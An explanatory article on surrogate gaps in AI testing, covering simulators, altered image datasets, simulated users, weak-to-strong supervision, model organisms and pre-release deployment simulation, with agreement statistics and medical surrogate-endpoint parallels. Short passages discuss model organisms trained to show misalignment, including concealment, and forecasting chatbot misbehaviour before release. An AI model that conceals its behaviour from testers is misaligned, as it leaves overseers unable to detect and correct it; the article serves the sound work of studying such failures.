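# When a surrogate gap predicts the real deployment gap

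## What a surrogate gap is and what it is asked to predict

In artificial intelligence (AI) testing, a surrogate gap is the drop in a measured quantity, such as accuracy, when a system moves from the conditions its developers worked in to a stand-in for the conditions of real use. Developers measure this drop to predict the one that will occur when people use the system. For example, a robotics company runs its robot in a simulated kitchen to estimate how well it will work in real ones. A chatbot company feeds old conversations to a new model to estimate how often the model will misbehave after release.

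### Training, testing and distribution shift

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Consider a model that detects tumours in microscope images of tissue. Its developers collect images from a few hospitals, ask pathologists to label each one as tumour or no tumour, and split the collection in two. An algorithm uses the larger part, the training data, to adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the pathologists' labels. The developers keep the smaller part, the test data, out of training. A model can do well on its training data by memorizing them, so the developers use the test score to measure generalization, which is how well the model handles examples it was not trained on.

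Both parts came from the same pile, so the test images share the training images' hospitals, scanners and staining chemicals. If another hospital buys the model and stains its tissue more darkly, the model may do worse there than it did on the test images. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on, where "distribution" means how often each kind of example turns up.

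*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten cases for studying such shifts, including tumour detection across hospitals. It treats data as a mixture of sources, such as hospitals, cameras or countries. Each source d has its own distribution P_d and makes up a share q_d of the data, so the overall distribution is the sum of q_d × P_d. In a subpopulation shift, the shares change among sources that the training data already covered, as when a clinic sees mostly patients from a group that was rare in training. In domain generalization, the model is applied to sources whose share in training was zero, such as the new hospital. Either kind of shift may lower the score, and the developers have to measure to find out whether it does.

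### The two gaps

Deployment means the real conditions of use. A surrogate is the environment, model or dataset that developers test in place of those conditions. If M is the measured quantity, then:

- surrogate gap = M in development − M on the surrogate
- deployment gap = M in development − M in deployment

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tumour model classifies 95% of its ordinary test images correctly. The developers artificially darken the images to imitate other hospitals' staining, and accuracy falls to 88%. At the new hospital, accuracy is 81%. The surrogate gap is 7 points and the deployment gap is 14, so the surrogate predicted only half the drop. Because both gaps are measured from the same 95%, the 7-point error in the predicted gap is also the error in the predicted score. For a single system, forecasting the gap and forecasting the score are therefore the same task.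 (Where a higher number is worse, as with a rate of harmful replies, the signs flip and the "drop" is a rise.) A surrogate that gets the score wrong can still be useful if it ranks systems correctly or shows which changes help, and each of those kinds of agreement has its own statistics.

Roboticists use similar terms for something slightly different. They speak of the "reality gap" or "sim-to-real gap", and Courchesne, Censi and Paull (2021), in *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains*, prefer the broader "domain gap". All three terms refer to the discrepancy between the surrogate and the real thing. In the example above, that corresponds to the 7 points by which the forecast was off. The surrogate gap is a different quantity, and it is also 7 points only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

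### Why developers test on a stand-in

Researchers often use a surrogate to save money and time. *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, calls trials on real robots the gold standard but also costly, slow and hard to reproduce. According to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), researchers who work on robots that handle objects typically compare their systems on only 20 to 30 real trials. A robot that succeeds in 15 of 25 trials has a measured success rate of 60% with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the trials can't reliably distinguish it from a rival that is somewhat better or worse. A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight.

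Other real trials are dangerous. An untested robot can break itself or its surroundings. A software agent, an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or placing orders, can also do damage if it has write access to many connected systems. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of agents built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots), notes that developers tend to test agents with this kind of access in a sandbox or against a mock-up. Some trials would be unethical, such as causing severe emotional dependence on an AI system in order to study it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) gives this example and proposes scenarios that model the underlying mechanisms under guardrails.

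Some trials are impossible. An unreleased model has no users to observe, and developers need the test results to decide whether to release it. Developers also can't run a trial of how people will supervise a system far more capable than themselves, because nobody could reliably check the system's work and judge whether the supervision succeeded.

The convenience of a surrogate has drawbacks. Paull and Courchesne, in *On Assessing the Value of Simulation for Robotics*, recall an old complaint in their field that simulators are "doomed to succeed". *Real-World AI Evaluation* warns that once a proxy no longer reflects real use, evaluators drift towards measuring whatever is easy to count, such as refusals that contain a certain keyword.

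### The kinds of surrogate

Altered datasets are the simplest kind of surrogate. Researchers create a synthetic shift by adding noise to photographs, swapping their backgrounds or recolouring handwritten digits, and the altered examples stand in for the unfamiliar data on which the model will later be used. A natural shift arises when someone collects new data, and developers can imitate one by holding out a whole hospital or country from training. The real outcome can be observed in most cases, but someone has to gather examples at the place of use and pay experts to label them.

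In robotics the usual surrogate is a simulator, a program that computes how objects move and what the robot's cameras would see. The simulated scene stands for the real room, and the system under test is the robot's policy, the trained program that chooses its actions. Courchesne and colleagues also count small, cheap robots that represent an expensive car as stand-ins, and Ligot uses a "pseudo-reality", a second simulation model that differs from the one in which engineers designed the robot's control software. Developers can observe the real outcome by running the policy on the real robot, though usually only a few dozen times.

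Simulated people are language models that play a human part. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which one model is told to act as a shop's customer, for instance one who wants to return an order, and chats with the agent under test. The benchmark's software then checks the shop's database and the agent's replies. Language models also replace human annotators, who grade or label a system's outputs. Researchers can compare these models with real people recruited for the same tasks, although a recruit who follows a script is still a stand-in for a customer with a real order to return.

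The weak-to-strong setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses a small model to represent human supervisors and a much larger one to represent an AI that surpasses them. The paper trains the small model on correct labels, has it label new examples, and trains the large model on those labels, mistakes included. It also trains the large model on correct labels to set a performance ceiling. The surrogate gap is how far the large model trained on the small model's labels falls short of that ceiling. The real outcome cannot be measured for the tasks that matter most here, because people cannot judge the answers and so there are no correct labels to score against.

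*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes model organisms, named after the fruit flies and mice of biology, as models that researchers intentionally train to show some behaviour or quirk, as a simplified proxy for bad behaviour that emerges by itself. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic made the case for them in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* as a way to learn what causes such failures and to test techniques for catching them. Testers know the right answer when the behaviour was planted, but may not when it arose naturally, especially if the behaviour is concealment. The real outcome is therefore observable only for failures that have already been discovered. For this reason, the post *Structural proxies* suggests instead studying problems that already occur naturally in current AI and share a structure with future ones.

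Replayed conversations are a surrogate for the traffic a chatbot will receive. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, called deployment simulation. The developers sample recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count the misbehaviour. The method uses recent conversations in place of future ones and a single reply in place of the rest of the exchange. After release, the developers run the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate the forecast was. If they stop the release because the forecast predicts too much misbehaviour, there is no real traffic to check it against.

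### Forecasting a system and forecasting a method

A good result on a surrogate can support a conclusion about how the tested system, such as a chatbot, will behave in deployment. It can also support the conclusion that a method, such as a training technique or a tool for detecting deception, will work on other systems because it worked on the ones tested. These two inferences need different evidence.

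Williams and colleagues forecast how a particular system will behave. The model that writes the replayed replies is the one OpenAI is about to release, and only its surroundings are a stand-in. Burns and colleagues are less interested in the large model in their experiments than in whether a training method would also work on later, more capable models supervised by people. Their model is therefore a stand-in too, which adds another way for the forecast to be wrong. Most work with model organisms has this form. A detector that finds a planted quirk is valuable for what it might find in a model where nobody planted anything, and Szablewski and colleagues argue that its scores will carry over to such a model only if the planting did not make the quirk unrealistically easy to find.

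Robotics has the same division. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) distinguishes simulations that estimate how a given policy will do on a real robot from benchmarks that compare learning algorithms on a fixed set of data. Simulators are also used to train policies, which doesn't require them to predict real-world performance. Courchesne and colleagues define a surrogate's value for training as the amount of real-world data a robot needs when it learns only in the real world, minus the amount it needs after practice on the surrogate. A simulator with widely varied lighting and friction might be excellent for training because it produces a policy that can cope with a wide range of conditions, even if scores in the simulator don't match performance in any real room.

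*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the most careful account of what a forecast about changes requires. It asks when a company can release a change to a language-model product based on offline tests, without an A/B test, which gives the change to a random share of users and compares them with the rest. The running example is a customer-support agent. In the offline test, a language model judges whether each sampled reply resolves the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The outcome that matters is whether the problem stays resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days.

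Teams usually validate such a test by checking that the judge agrees with human graders on individual replies, or that the test ranks different models as people would. Schultzberg argues that neither check shows what the company wants to know, which is whether a change that raises the offline score also improves the real outcome. Suppose ten support agents range from useless to excellent. Almost any sensible test will rank them correctly. But if someone rewrites the best agent's instructions so that its replies sound more thorough, the judge may score them higher while more customers give up and telephone. Schultzberg takes the word "surrogate" from medicine, where this problem has long been known. A biological marker can track survival across patients even when a drug that improves the marker does not improve survival.

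In his notation, a change has a true effect on the offline test and a true effect τ_Y on the real outcome. The team sees only X, a noisy measurement of the offline effect. The team needs P(τ_Y ≤ 0 | X = x, C), the probability that the change does no good or does harm, given that its measured offline improvement is x and it belongs to a class C of comparable changes.

The unit of evidence is therefore the change, not the test case. A team can replay a million conversations to measure the offline effect of one new prompt precisely, and it still has only one data point on whether offline effects predict real ones. It needs many past changes with both effects measured. For a safety technique, the units are the systems on which someone has tried it and later seen the result. The next case must also resemble the past ones. Schultzberg assumes that old and new changes are draws from the same population,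 and calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. The assumption is much easier to defend for the next revision of a support agent's instructions than for a safety technique that developers carry over from present models to far more capable ones.

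## Deciding what must agree and measuring the agreement

A surrogate can agree with deployment in one respect and not in another, so testers should name the decision they face before they pick a statistic. A company needs level agreement if it will release a chatbot only when fewer than 1 in 10,000 replies give dangerous medical advice, because it compares the rate on the surrogate with a fixed limit. A warehouse choosing among three robot policies needs only rank agreement, because a simulator that scores all three 20 points too high still ranks them correctly. A developer deciding whether to adopt a new training technique needs effect agreement, which means that when the technique raises the surrogate score, it also raises the real score by an amount the developer can predict.

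Close agreement in level also limits the errors in ranking and in the measured effect of the technique. Suppose every surrogate score is within 1 point of the deployment score, including the scores of systems trained with the new technique. Then any two systems that differ by more than 2 points on the surrogate are in the right order, and the measured effect of the technique is off by at most 2 points. But a surrogate can rank systems correctly and measure the effect accurately even if its scores are far from the deployment scores.

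### Level agreement

For scores such as accuracy, the simplest measure of agreement is the mean absolute error, which is the size of the difference between surrogate and deployment scores, averaged over systems. If the differences all have about the same size and direction, testers can correct for them later with a few paired trials.

Absolute differences work badly for rare events. If developers forecast 1 harmful reply per 100,000 and the real rate is 10, the error is only 0.009 percentage points, but users receive ten times as many harmful replies as the developers expected. For rates like these, Williams and colleagues use the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the forecast rate and r₂ is the real rate. A forecast of 2 per 100,000 against a real rate of 6 has an error of 3×, and so does a forecast of 6 against a real rate of 2.

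The ratio is infinite if one of the rates is zero. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues replace each rate K/N, meaning K bad replies among N, with (K + ½)/(N + 1). Suppose graders find no bad replies in 100,000 simulated ones and 3 in 100,000 real ones. The adjusted rates are about 0.5 and 3.5 per 100,000, so the error is 7×. If the developers had simulated only 10,000 replies and found no bad ones, the adjusted forecast would be about 5 per 100,000 and the error only 1.4×. The smaller test looks more accurate because it contains less information, so anyone who reports this statistic for rare events should also give the counts. For their hypothesis tests, Williams and colleagues used the raw counts and scored each forecast by the probability it had assigned to the counts that later occurred.

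### Rank agreement

The most common statistic for comparing two sets of scores is the Pearson correlation coefficient, r. Let s_i be the surrogate score of system i, d_i its deployment score, and s̄ and d̄ the averages over all systems. Then:

r = Σ(s_i − s̄)(d_i − d̄) / √[Σ(s_i − s̄)² × Σ(d_i − d̄)²]

If you plot each system's surrogate score against its deployment score, Pearson's r is +1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no linear relationship. Adding 20 points to every surrogate score leaves r unchanged, so a high r does not show that the surrogate scores are close to the deployment scores.

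Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, ran navigation models both in a simulator and on a real robot, and called the correlation (r) between the two sets of scores the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). Roboticists still use SRCC, but the data points aren't always robot policies. In *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026), each point is an object that the robot has to move. A high SRCC across objects means that the simulator predicts which objects are difficult, but it gives no evidence that the simulator can identify the better of two policies.

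Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks instead of the scores. If no two systems tie, ρ = 1 − 6Σk_i² / [n(n² − 1)], where n is the number of systems and k_i is the difference between system i's two ranks. Spearman's ρ suits a simulator that puts policies in the right order but gives the good ones similar scores near 100%, which would lower Pearson's r.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, object that ρ ignores the size of a mistake. Swapping two policies that are almost equally good costs as much as swapping a good one with a bad one. They propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Let R_i be the real score of policy i. For each pair of policies:

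- violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise
- MMRV = (1/N) × Σ_i max_j violation(i, j), where N is the number of policies

MMRV takes the largest gap in real performance between each policy and any policy the simulator misranks it against, then averages these gaps over all policies. Lower is better. Suppose three policies succeed in 70%, 66% and 40% of real trials. A simulator that swaps the top two has an MMRV of (4 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 2.7 percentage points. If it swaps the bottom two instead, the MMRV is (0 + 26 + 26)/3, or about 17.3 points. Spearman's ρ is 0.5 in both cases.

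MMRV can also mislead when policies perform similarly. If they are all within 3 points of each other in reality, no violation can exceed 3 points, so even a simulator that ranks them at random gets a good MMRV. Li and colleagues sensibly report r as well, since it tends to be low in such cases.

### Scores that agree and gaps that don't

All of these statistics compare scores, not gaps. For a single system it makes no difference which of the two you forecast, but across several systems they can give opposite answers. Consider five invented models:

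| Model | Development | Surrogate | Deployment | Surrogate gap | Deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 85 | 74 | 66 | 11 | 19 |
| C | 80 | 68 | 62 | 12 | 18 |
| D | 75 | 62 | 58 | 13 | 17 |
| E | 70 | 56 | 54 | 14 | 16 |

The surrogate scores correlate with the deployment scores at +1, but the surrogate gaps correlate with the deployment gaps at −1. Someone who wants the best model would correctly choose A from its surrogate score. Someone who wants the model that loses least when conditions change would also choose A, because it has the smallest surrogate gap, but A loses the most in deployment.

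This happens because the surrogate widens the score differences between models and deployment narrows them. Neighbouring models are 5 points apart in development, 6 on the surrogate and 4 in deployment. In general, if a score under new conditions equals a + b × (development score), the gap is (1 − b) × (development score) − a. As models improve, the gap shrinks if b is above 1 and grows if b is below 1. Here b is 1.2 for the surrogate and 0.8 for deployment, so the surrogate gap shrinks as the deployment gap grows. A correlation of −1 is as predictive as one of +1, so a team could use this pattern if it had past deployment data to learn it from. Without that data, the team would probably assume, wrongly, that a smaller surrogate gap means a smaller deployment gap.

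Both gaps are calculated from the same measured development score, so chance errors in that score can also make unrelated gaps look correlated across models. If the score is 3 points too high for one model, both of its gaps come out 3 points too large. Testers can avoid this by measuring the development score on two separate samples and using one of the two scores for each gap.

Suppose a training method then raises every model's surrogate score by 6 points but leaves its deployment score unchanged. Among the original five models, 6 extra points on the surrogate went with 4 extra points in deployment, so a developer would expect a gain of 4 and get 0. The developer would be unlikely to notice the problem from the correlation, which is still +1 among the five retrained models and 0.94 across all ten.

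The SRCC compares existing systems, not the effects of changes, a weakness Schultzberg also found in offline tests validated by ranking. Yet Kadian and colleagues suggest that if the SRCC is close to 1, researchers can develop and test purely in simulation, confident that improvements will carry over to robots. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, also presents it as a measure of whether improvements carry over.

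### Effect agreement in medicine

Outcomes that medical researchers care about, such as survival, can take years to observe, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as a blood test result or the size of a tumour.

A famous failure involved the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, which the US Food and Drug Administration had approved because they suppressed arrhythmia. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at higher risk of sudden death, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing those beats with drugs saves lives. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, and included only those whose extra beats had already responded to one of the drugs. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died within an average of 10 months, compared with 22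 of 725 (3.0%) on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogate endpoints. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe it as the pioneering step in the field. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The central condition, now known as the Prentice criterion, is:

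f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

Here f(T | S) is the distribution of the true outcome among patients with a given surrogate value. The condition means that once you know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict their outcome. The invented training method fails this condition because model A, trained without the method, and model B, trained with it, both score 80 on the surrogate, but A scores 70 in deployment and B scores 66.

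A strong correlation between S and T cannot replace this condition. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) demonstrates this with two straight lines, one for each group. To use invented numbers, suppose a patient's harm equals the surrogate value in the control group and twice the surrogate value in the treated group. The correlation is perfect within each group, but if the treatment lowers the average surrogate value from 10 to 7, average harm rises from 10 to 14. The paper gives a possible real case, a trial in which the drug finasteride reduced the number of prostate cancers but increased the share that were high-grade.

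The Prentice criterion is hard to verify because researchers have to show that the treatment has no remaining effect once they account for the surrogate, and failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none. One alternative was to estimate the proportion of the treatment's effect that the surrogate explains. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) reports an estimate of 134% for two ovarian cancer trials, although a proportion cannot exceed 100%.

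Their own solution was to collect many trials and treat each as one data point. In trial i, let α_i be the treatment's effect on the surrogate and β_i its effect on the true outcome. In the simpler version of their model, the trial-level association is:

R²_trial = cov(α, β)² / [var(α) × var(β)]

R²_trial is the squared correlation, across trials, between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. It is 1 if the first effect predicts the second exactly. A separate quantity, R²_indiv, measures how closely the surrogate and the true outcome are associated in individual patients, after adjusting for treatment and trial.

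Buyse and colleagues tested whether time to disease progression could stand in for survival in ovarian cancer. They had only four trials, so they split the two largest by treatment centre to get 50 units. R²_trial was 0.94 and R²_indiv was 0.89, and they accepted the surrogate. They also tested whether vision at six months could stand in for vision at one year in macular degeneration, an eye disease, and rejected it with values of 0.69 and 0.48. The ovarian R²_trial deserves some caution because some centres had as few as two patients. The same patients supply both α_i and β_i, so chance differences between the treatment groups can push both estimates in the same direction.

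The two levels of association can differ enormously. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a review by Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), discusses 12 trials in which 11,955 breast cancer patients received drugs before surgery. Patients whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery had relapses and similar events at 0.44 times the rate of the others. Yet R²_trial was 0.03, so how much a treatment increased the number of disappearing tumours was almost useless for predicting how much it reduced relapses.

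The review gives several explanations, and each has a likely counterpart in AI testing. Patients with milder disease do well on both measures whatever the treatment, much as a more capable model may score higher on both a surrogate and the real task. A treatment can also affect survival by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Doctors also react to the surrogate, and may treat a patient more aggressively if a tumour has not disappeared. Similarly, a company that sees a bad safety score may add filters before release, so the real outcome is better than the test predicted.

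A surrogate can also become less predictive over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, R²_trial for progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival was 0.98 in 10 older trials, run when patients had few other options after their first treatment failed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the fall to the growing number of effective later treatments. An AI company that validates an offline test against one generation of products may likewise need to repeat the validation when the product or its users change.

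Validating a surrogate for one kind of treatment does not validate it for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart disease, but *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* points out that combined hormone replacement therapy lowers cholesterol and increases heart disease. People can also generalize too far from a surrogate's failure. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result to many heart patients who were quite different from those in the trial.

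The frameworks that *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* compares all require a trial-level correlation of at least 0.6. Weir and Taylor think that context should matter as well, and describe a more practical number, the surrogate threshold effect. This is the smallest improvement in the surrogate from which researchers can conclude that the true outcome will improve too. An AI team with a record of past changes could similarly calculate the smallest offline gain for which the prediction interval for the real gain excludes zero. If that threshold is larger than any gain the team usually sees, the team can't base its decisions on the offline test alone, even if the correlation is high.

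### Proxy usefulness

Courchesne and colleagues developed their own measures for robotics, where the developer may care about several outcomes at once. They first reject the approach of sending the same commands to the simulated and the real robot and comparing the sensor readings, because it treats every discrepancy as equally important, whether or not it affects the task. For example, a simulator with the wrong wallpaper might be adequate for testing whether a robot can stay in its lane.

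Their Proxy Predictivity Value (PPV) compares task performance instead. If M_i is the i-th performance measure and β_i is a weight chosen by the developer, then for a given agent (the robot's control program):

PPV = Σ_i β_i × |M_i(surrogate) − M_i(deployment)|

Despite the name, a lower value is better. With one measure and a weight of 1, the value is the absolute error for a single system, so it measures level agreement. A drawback of the weights is that someone has to decide how many metres of driving are worth one second without a crash.

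The Proxy Relative Predictivity Value (PRPV) avoids the weights by comparing agents in pairs. For agents i and j, a_ij is 1 if i is at least as good as j on every measure, 0 if it is at most as good on every measure, and 0.5 if each is better at something. Then:

PRPV = Σ_i,j |a_ij(surrogate) − a_ij(deployment)|

A PRPV of 0 means the surrogate reproduces every comparison. The five invented models have a PRPV of 0, although their PPVs run from 2 to 10. Like Spearman's ρ, PRPV ignores how large a mix-up is. It also tends to grow with the number of agents, so values from studies of different sizes aren't comparable.

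Courchesne and colleagues checked PRPV on ten programs that drive a miniature car along a lane, measuring distance travelled and time survived. They varied the simulator's steering-bias setting, whose correct value they knew to be zero. PRPV was best at zero and got steadily worse on either side. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one setting in one simple task.

They also showed that a simulator that predicts real performance poorly can still be useful for training. A driving program trained only on real data needed 9,000 labelled examples to reach its best performance. One trained first in a simulator with the camera at 19 degrees needed 250. With the camera at 3 or 35 degrees, the simulator-trained program drove very badly on the real car at first, but it needed only 1,000 or 750 real examples, respectively, to reach that level.

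### Small samples and wide ranges

Testers often have real results for only a few systems. Five systems can be ordered in 120 ways. If the surrogate were unrelated to deployment, each ordering would be equally likely, so a perfect match would occur by luck with probability 1/120. A two-sided test also counts the perfectly reversed ordering, so p = 2/120, or 0.017. If the surrogate swaps one pair of neighbours, ρ falls to 0.9. Four orderings have one such swap, so with the perfect match, five are at least this good. Counting their reversals makes ten, so p = 10/120, or 0.083. With five systems, only a perfect ordering is therefore significant at the two-sided 5% level. With four systems, even a perfect ordering isn't significant, because p = 2/24, which is also 0.083.

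Passing such a test only makes it unlikely that the surrogate is worthless. A confidence interval is more informative. By the usual approximation, an r of 0.90 has a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.99 with five systems, and from about 0.59 to 0.98 with nine. The systems also have to be reasonably independent. Five saved versions of a model from one training run are closer to one system than to five. If testers search over the simulator's settings until the correlation is high, as Kadian and colleagues did, they should confirm the result on systems they left out of the search.

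The spread of ability among the systems matters as much as their number. Suppose each deployment score equals the surrogate score plus an unrelated error. If σ_s is the standard deviation of the surrogate scores and σ_e that of the errors, then on average:

r = σ_s / √(σ_s² + σ_e²)

Suppose a surrogate is typically wrong by 5 points (σ_e = 5). If the systems range from useless to excellent (σ_s = 20), r is 0.97. If they are all good (σ_s = 3), r is 0.51, even though the surrogate is equally accurate in both cases. A researcher can therefore produce an impressive correlation by including a few terrible systems, but a company usually chooses between good ones.

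A good surrogate can also look bad when the systems being compared span a narrow range of performance. If 25 real trials per robot policy give a standard error of about 10 points, and the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of only 10 points, even a perfect simulator would reach an r of only about 0.71. The correlation can also be low when nearly every system gets close to full marks on the surrogate, as most of Kadian and colleagues' models did for success in the simulator, because the surrogate scores then vary too little to track differences in real performance.

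Williams and colleagues' simulation-based forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour show how a wide range of rates can inflate a correlation. Across 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehaviour, their predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some types of misbehaviour are many times more common than others, so almost any forecast that reflects which ones are common will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the release whose outcomes they had not seen when they fixed their forecasts, the average forecast score was no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts did beat that assumption for most of the types whose rates changed by at least half, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

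## Testing on altered and held-out datasets

Researchers can easily check altered datasets against natural ones, because running a trained image classifier on a few thousand more photographs takes little computation. An image classifier is a model that labels the object in a picture, for example as a lighthouse or a strawberry. Much of the evidence comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The synthetic shifts are ImageNet's test photographs, blurred or otherwise altered, and the natural shifts are new pictures of the same kinds of object.

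### Effective robustness

More accurate models tend to do better on every test set, so a good score on shifted data doesn't show that a training technique has made a model robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. One scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on shifted ones. The other scores 90% and 76%, so it does better on the shifted photographs even though it loses 14 points instead of 5.

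Their solution is to compare each model with others of the same ordinary accuracy. Let acc₁(f) be the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues take 78 standard models, trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness, and fit a line β that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model is its distance above that line:

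ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Suppose standard models that score 80% on ordinary photographs usually score 68% on the shifted ones. A model that scores 80% on the ordinary photographs but 71% on the shifted ones has an effective robustness of 3 points. Statisticians call this a residual, the difference between a result and the value a fitted line predicts.

A technique can raise effective robustness just by lowering ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is model f with the technique applied. A useful technique makes both measures positive. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images that an algorithm has altered to fool it, often does not. On a test of neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of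 −8.5 points. A developer who looked only at the gap would have adopted a technique that made the classifier less accurate on both test sets.

### Do synthetic shifts predict natural ones?

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions, such as noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy compression, as well as adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes computed to make a model fail. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Others used photographs of objects in unusual scenes, frames from videos, and photographs that an earlier classifier had got wrong.

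They found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts. Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. The other natural shifts gave similar results. These correlations may be low partly because hardly any technique helped much on ImageNetV2, which left little variation to predict. That is also a problem for developers, because techniques that worked well on corrupted images did almost nothing for new photographs.

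No single corruption was a consistent predictor either, though some were better than others. Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur, for example, correlated relatively well with robustness to newly collected datasets. But Taori and colleagues point out that training on brightened or blurred images did not make models substantially more robust to those datasets. Surrogate endpoints in medicine have the same problem, since a treatment can improve the surrogate without improving the outcome it predicts.

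Training on much more data was the main exception, but it did not help consistently. The best such model on ImageNetV2 used 300 million extra images and reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another model trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) disputed the general conclusion. The researchers collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs and compared them with simulated blur. They used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, as the baseline and tested nine alternatives. Several used data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images. AugMix applies random combinations of simple edits, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a deliberately damaged neural network. The table gives error rates in percent for some of the models.

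| Model | Ordinary photographs | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| Larger model (ResNet-152) | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |
| With AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| With adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

Eight of the nine alternatives reduced error on both simulated and real blur, and the ninth, adversarial training, increased it on both. The effects on simulated and real blur correlate at about 0.88. This is evidence of effect agreement, which is rarer and more valuable than a correlation among scores. Better accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain all of it, because the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix reduced error on both kinds of blur while making the model slightly worse on ordinary photographs. The effects differed in size, though, with that combination cutting error by 20 points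 on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur.

The gains also carried over to ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced the error there from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues analysed the same models and also found a substantial improvement, with an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

But the gains did not carry over to photographs from another country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to identify types of business from street photographs of shopfronts in North America. Error was 27.2% on similar photographs and 56.7% on shopfronts in France. AugMix lowered the French error only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. Changing the year or the camera made little difference to any model. On a set of clothing photographs with changes in viewpoint, size and zoom, the techniques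 again improved results little beyond what the models' ordinary accuracy predicted.

The two groups' results are compatible. Performance on artificial blur and distorted textures predicts performance on blurry photographs and paintings because those natural shifts also change blur and texture. It is of little use for predicting performance on French architecture. A developer should therefore choose an alteration that imitates the change expected in deployment, and should not treat an average over many corruptions as a measure of general robustness.

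*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) tries to improve the average score across corruptions. It sorts corruptions into categories by how much they overlap, so that a benchmark with five kinds of noise and one kind of blur doesn't count nearly the same weakness five times. The paper recommends considering the number of categories, the balance among them and the size of the benchmark, and uses these criteria to build ImageNet-Syn2Nat. Even a balanced mixture of corruptions can't represent a natural change that none of them resembles.

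### Accuracy on the line

For many shifts, developers can forecast performance without any surrogate. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on ordinary and shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The models ranged from simple statistical methods to large neural networks and differed in training time and amount of training data. On many shifts, nearly all of them fell on one straight line.

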